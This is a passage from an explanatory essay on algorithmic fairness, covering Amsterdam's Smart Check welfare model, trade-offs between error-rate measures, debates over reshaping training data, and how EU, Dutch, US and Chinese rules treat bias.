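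The excess of investigations is easier to explain than the reversal. Suppose a combination of features is twice as common in applications that deserve investigation as in those that do not. In training data split half and half, two-thirds of the applications with that combination deserve investigation, so the model gives them a score of 0.67 and flags them. If only 7% of all applications deserve investigation, the share among those with the combination is (2 × 7) / (2 × 7 + 93), or 13%. The model would still flag all of them, and 87% of those flags would be wrong.

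Under the same assumptions, an application with a true 56% chance of deserving investigation would get a score of about 0.94. The threshold of 0.56 was therefore probably much too low, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could easily have raised it. But a low threshold alone does not explain why the mistakes shifted from one nationality to another and from men to women.

Nobody has explained the reversal. Reweighting may have overcorrected, as the filter did for the bank with a threshold of 0.40. The city balanced the labels of people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, and that balance may not hold among all applicants. This could explain the change in the nationality bias, but the city did not reweight by sex, so any effect on women would have to come through features related to both sex and nationality.

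Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is a 22% difference, but chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the difference would still be 22%, but chance would be an unlikely explanation. Readers therefore need the number of mistakes, as well as the percentage difference, to judge whether chance could explain it.

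The evidence has other limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match those in its bias report, though the conclusions were similar. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person also reviewing each application.

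Even so, few cases are as well documented as Amsterdam's. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found comparatively few independent evaluations of systems that governments have used. In Amsterdam, journalists obtained the model and results from before and after reweighting, which show that a correction can pass a city's tests and still fail within a few months of use.

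Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. The city went back to using its caseworkers instead, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back was also a decision, since the old process had biases too.

In a later letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam announced a new pilot to find out whether bias affected enforcement. The pilot would add random checks to those prompted by a suspicion. Random checks would also provide results for people whom nobody had reason to suspect, which Smart Check's training data lacked.

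### Why the error rates conflict

Amsterdam tried to equalise the false positive share, but it could have chosen another measure. The original model's published figures show how much this choice matters.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

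The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants had a higher false discovery rate, meaning a larger share of the flags on them were wrong.

These figures are enough to calculate each group's base rate, here the share of applications that deserved investigation. The false positive share divides the number of wrongly flagged applications by all applications in the group, while the false positive rate divides it by only those that were in order. Dividing the share by the rate therefore gives the proportion of applications that were in order. For Dutch applicants, this is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, which leaves a base rate of 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, it is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, which leaves a base rate of 60%.

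Both base rates are far above the 7% of people whom caseworkers flagged, so they cannot describe Amsterdam's welfare applicants in general. The gap between the two base rates may reflect real differences in the tested applications, or it may reflect whom staff chose to investigate and how they judged what they found. Whatever its cause, the gap limits which error rates can be equal.

Suppose a new model flags half of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't, in both groups.

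| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve investigation | 470 | 600 |
| Rightly flagged | 235 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 159 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 29% |

The groups have equal false positive rates but different false discovery rates. The non-Dutch group contains more applications that should be flagged and fewer that should not, so a smaller share of its flags are mistakes.

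The city could also make the false discovery rates equal, but only by finding fewer real problems among non-Dutch applicants. With 120 wrong flags, a false discovery rate of 40% requires about 177 right ones instead of 300. The model would then catch 30% of the non-Dutch applications that deserve investigation and 50% of the Dutch ones. When base rates differ between groups, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate can both be equal only if the true positive rate is unequal, or if the model never wrongly flags anyone.

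The arithmetic rules out making every gap zero at once, but a model with large gaps can still improve on several measures without getting worse on the others. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it states that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another".

The original Amsterdam model is an example. Suppose the city had cancelled a third of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random.

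| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch before | Non-Dutch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 35.4% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 11.8% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 29.3% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 39.5% |

Four of the gaps shrink. The gap in the false discovery rate stays the same, because a random third of the flags contains the same proportion of wrong flags as the full set. This shows that a trade-off between the measures is not inevitable, but it would not be a good policy. The city would miss more applications that deserved investigation, and it would have to use nationality in individual decisions, which the law may forbid.

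The Amsterdam results come from one correction to one model. Reweighting the data reduced the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the original model was already more likely to flag wrongly. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

The city's own measure could also hide a difference that applicants would care about. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applications in each group, the false positive shares would have been equal. But only 40% of non-Dutch applications were in order, compared with 53% of Dutch ones, so a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

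The measure does have a practical advantage, since the city needs only the size of each group and the results of the investigations to calculate it. To calculate the false positive rate, the city also needs to know how many of the applications it never investigated were in order.

Better information about applicants would ease the conflict between error rates by reducing errors. A model that made no mistakes would have a false positive rate and a false discovery rate of zero in both groups. With these base rates, it would still flag 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones.

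## Who decides which goals the data should carry

Amsterdam officials had to choose which error to equalise before they could call the city's welfare model fair. Magerman's advice to curate data towards a target requires the same kind of choice, but he does not say who should make it when a company and the public disagree, or when members of the public disagree among themselves.

Suppose a bank, a regulator and two families look at the mortgage files for Groups A and B. The bank wants few failed loans. The regulator wants to be sure the bank refuses nobody because of race. One family thinks everyone with the same credit score should get the same answer. The other thinks the bank should take into account that lenders turned Group B's parents away. They could agree on every figure in the files and still disagree about what the bank should do.

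### Keep the data accurate and let policy do the rest

One answer is that training data should describe the world as it is, and that people who dislike the result should change the world rather than the data. In the earlier example, at least 30 loans fail if the bank approves 80 people in Group B to match Group A. If the bank gets to 80 approvals by editing its files until the model predicts that only 10% of these loans will fail, it will set aside money for 8 failures and face at least 30. With accurate files, the bank would know about those failures in advance. A parliament that wanted those 80 families to own homes could guarantee the loans, and voters could see the cost.

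Accurate data is also useful to people who disagree about goals. A bank, a housing charity and a regulator can all start from the same estimate of who will repay and apply their own thresholds. Data edited to suit one of them is less useful to the others, and outsiders cannot easily detect the edits in a finished model.

Records are often inaccurate before anyone corrects them for bias. The clerks' refusals, the hospital's costs and the police's arrests all stood in for what the user wanted to know. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) makes this point in reply to people who see bias correction as tampering with the truth. Alice Xiang, global head of AI ethics at Sony Group and a lead research scientist at Sony AI, argues that every model already contains errors because it is an approximation built on other approximations. She argues that developers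 should correct those errors in the direction that favours equity.

Leaving the rest to policy also assumes that somebody will make the policy. If parliament never guarantees the loans, an accurate model will keep turning down most of the same families.

### Shape the data towards a fairer outcome

Xiang compares AI to a mirror. Representative data keeps the mirror from warping, but an accurate reflection of an unjust society is still unflattering. Her main argument for going beyond representative data is that predicting differs from deciding. She thinks reducing bias matters less when predicting who will be rearrested, because reflecting society's biases makes the prediction more accurate. But deciding whom to keep in jail requires a view about how a court ought to treat people. She attributes many of AI's harms to developers who confuse prediction with decision.

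She also argues that collecting a diverse set of faces, though very hard, is easier than changing how billions of people recognise faces. She thinks that because people build AI, they have a stronger duty to keep it from entrenching old injustices.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that developers should change the training data. The bank can keep an accurate forecast of repayment and change only the decision, for instance by accepting more risk on first homes. Correcting the data also requires knowing which way it is wrong. Xiang wants developers to separate the effects of over-policing from the crimes people committed, but her study of arrests with Fogliato and colleagues suggests that the error may run in opposite directions for assault and drug offences. A developer who knew only that arrest data was biased could easily adjust an assault score in the wrong direction.

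Xiang's case is strongest for image generators, because a request for a picture of a chief executive has no correct answer. The developer could match the share of women among the heads of large American companies, match their share among managers worldwide, or show men and women equally often. Leaving the data alone would also be a choice, since it would preserve any skew it contains. Studies she cites found that photographs on Flickr, a common source of training images, overrepresent the Western developed countries where most of its users live. If the generator always shows men, people will use those pictures in films and advertisements, which will spread the stereotype further.

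Reshaping the data gives power to whoever does it, as Xiang acknowledges in discussing synthetic data. She compares creating such data to asking an artist to draw all of humankind. The artist might vary the skin tones and faces but give everyone a similar body, similar clothes and the living standard of the American middle class.

### Compare the system with the people it replaces

In *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, David Moschella (2022) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that an AI system only has to be less biased than the judge, doctor or loan officer who would otherwise decide. He says experts trust their gut feelings, resist admitting mistakes and avoid criticising their colleagues. He thinks developers can correct a model with better data more easily than anyone can correct a profession.

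Moschella's point is fair, since critics often compare software with an ideal decision-maker who doesn't exist. When Amsterdam gave up its model, it went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own. But Moschella reports no measurements, and the result of a comparison depends on what people measure. In the hiring study by Li and colleagues, the ordinary model found stronger candidates than the recruiters did but chose fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The employer might judge the model better than the recruiters, while a civil rights group might judge it worse.

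Moschella also distinguishes unconscious bias from conscious bias. Few organisations set out to discriminate, and he expects developers to fix most accidental faults as their data improves. Some results will still offend people, and society may then expect developers to train systems to produce more desirable ones. Software designed to remove "bad" unconscious biases would then entrench "good" conscious ones. He doubts there are consistently right answers. Conservatives may want a system that treats everyone the same, while liberals may want it to allow for past inequities, and policy follows whichever view prevails at the time.

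This describes well what Magerman had proposed two months earlier, but it does not refute the proposal. A bank also makes a conscious choice when it leaves the data alone, knowing that its model turns away most of Group B.

All of these views support correcting a false record, such as a clerk's refusal of somebody who would have repaid. They conflict when the record is accurate but the circumstances behind it are unjust, because changing the outcome then leaves somebody worse off. Governments have begun to write rules that affect this choice.

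### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its main data rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people for credit or sort job applications. Under the current text of these rules, the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must manage how they collect data and where it comes from, how they label and clean it, and what they assume it measures. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used, and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also look for and take steps against biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially when a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as in predictive policing.

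Under Article 10, developers judge whether data is representative and complete "in view of the intended purpose". The company chooses that purpose, but European law on discrimination and fundamental rights limits how it may pursue it. The article sets no target such as equal approval rates, so it is closer to the view that data should describe the world than to Magerman's remedy. A developer could collect complete and representative records of medical costs and still overlook sick patients who receive little care. Developers must spell out what the data measures, which gives them a chance to notice this problem, but someone still has to ask whether cost is a good measure of need.

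As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, they begin on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A company that puts a credit model into service before the duties begin can generally keep using it without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the model's design.

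European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, but a bank can't check whether its model makes more mistakes about an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to it. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation moved this permission into a new Article 4a, which already applies, and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. The European Union gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits.

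To use sensitive data to find and correct bias, an organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected and record why it needed it. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be necessary, but lawmakers restored the test of strict necessity, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Article 4a does not require the organisations it newly covers to look for bias, so a company that does not want to check how its system treats a minority can decline to use the permission.

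The law also protects some groups better than others. Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2018 that most discrimination statutes cover only listed characteristics, such as skin colour, while a system can sort people into new categories that the statutes don't list. A lender that refused everyone with an old phone might treat poor people unfairly without breaking such a statute.

### Why measuring bias is not enough

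The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, asked Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, how closely numerical tests of fairness match the legal test for discrimination. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, Weerts (2026) concluded that the two overlap but that numerical tests can never replace a court's judgment.

One of her examples is a program that selects fewer women than men for interviews because men in that industry have more years of experience. If the gap disappears when the employer compares men and women with equal experience, experience explains the gap, but the employer still has to justify it. The employer must show that it has a legitimate aim, that selecting on experience serves this aim, that no reasonable alternative would achieve it with less harm, and that the benefit outweighs the harm. An alternative can count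 as reasonable even if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well, so the law may require an employer to give up some performance for the sake of equality.

No set percentage separates lawful gaps in selection rates from unlawful ones. Computer scientists often cite an American rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the comparison group's, but Weerts points out that it has no standing in Dutch law. How a gap is described can also affect people's judgment. A selection rate of 30% is 5 percentage points higher than one of 25%, but it is also 20% higher, which sounds much worse.

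Weerts is also sceptical of methods that adjust the data or the model until a gap closes, because they ignore what caused it. If an employer suspects that past recruiters were prejudiced, it still doesn't know which rejected applicants deserved the job. Equalising the error rates might select those people, but only by luck. She interviewed 14 data specialists in Dutch public and semi-public organisations, and none reported using such methods. The sample is small, but it suggests that these methods have had little effect on Dutch government practice, despite the large academic literature on them.

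The institute concludes in its own guidance, *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), that an organisation may not use an algorithm that selects too many people from a protected group without justification if nobody can find a solution. Where the statistics are uncertain, the institute recommends leaving the doubtful feature out. Removing the feature may help less than the institute hopes because, as Weerts notes, a retrained model can reproduce the gap if the label itself correlates with a protected characteristic. The developer would then need a different label.

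Several of the specialists told Weerts that they should not be the ones to weigh an algorithm's benefits against its harms, and some thought their organisations left too much of this to developers. For example, some people consider it proportionate to treat the use of cash as a sign of fraud, while others think the link is too weak because there are many honest reasons to pay in cash, and no measurement of the model can settle that disagreement. In 2026 a Dutch state commission, the Staatscommissie, similarly found that governments often present profiling as a technical choice, and that there is often no explicit democratic decision about whether to do it at all.

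*Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Eindhoven university magazine Cursor, reports that Weerts thinks fraud algorithms can be acceptable in some cases if governments build them properly. But doing so is expensive, and she suggests the money might be better spent on preventing fraud.

### American law pulls both ways

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating somebody differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. A lender that ignores a racial gap in approvals risks a claim of disparate impact, but if it closes the gap by using applicants' race, it risks a claim of disparate treatment.

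Xiang explains that the second risk has grown because the Supreme Court has moved from the view that the law should help to dismantle the effects of past discrimination towards the view that it should stop institutions from classifying people by race. When the court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, it held that race may never count against an applicant. It also objected to Harvard comparing each class's racial make-up with the previous year's. An admissions officer could once monitor such figures without writing down how much race mattered, but a programmer has to give the computer an explicit number.

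Xiang therefore thinks courts could find many methods of correcting bias illegal, though this is her prediction, not a description of a ruling on algorithms. The legal risk probably varies by method. Setting a lower threshold for one race means some applicants lose a place or a loan because of their race, while photographing more dark-skinned women takes nothing from anyone else. Magerman's filter falls in between, because it deletes past refusals based on the applicants' race but doesn't need to use the race of new applicants.

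Ignoring race does not remove its effects, because other data can act as a proxy for it. Xiang argues that developers usually need data on race to detect and correct these effects. She worries that the law will encourage companies not to look for them, or to do nothing about the ones they find.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and that July Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Paul Hastings, advised lenders in *Disparate Impact Lives* to keep testing their models. They noted that state agencies and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims, as Massachusetts had just done against Earnest. States can also enforce some federal lending laws, and several were hiring staff who had recently left federal agencies. A state may therefore investigate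 a model that federal agencies largely ignore. These rules govern how a system behaves, and the company still decides how to collect and label the data.

A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, concerns the language models that federal agencies buy. It told agencies to choose models that are ideologically neutral and answer factual questions truthfully. Suppliers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This order also governs how models behave, but a supplier that wants to change its model's answers may well change the instructions it gives to raters.

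A neutrality requirement still depends on someone's view of what counts as ideology. The order cites "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example, so it reflects the goal of the administration that signed it. A company that trains an image generator to show women in half its images of chief executives might see this as correcting a skewed set of photographs, while an official might see it as the kind of distortion the order was meant to stop. Xiang had predicted in 2024 that attempts at more balanced images would be politically fraught.

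### China's rules for generative AI

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, regulate how training data is collected and labelled and how the finished service behaves. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers must use lawful sources and take steps to make their training data more accurate, objective and diverse. They must write clear labelling rules and check samples of the labels. They must also guard against discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age, when they choose training data and design algorithms. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that calls for overthrowing the political system.

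The state's goal therefore applies at every stage and to every company that serves the Chinese public. An American company can avoid the July 2025 order by not selling to the federal government. China's measures call for both accuracy and loyalty, and a developer may not be able to provide both. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, the model that described China as a democracy was the one trained on state-scripted news.
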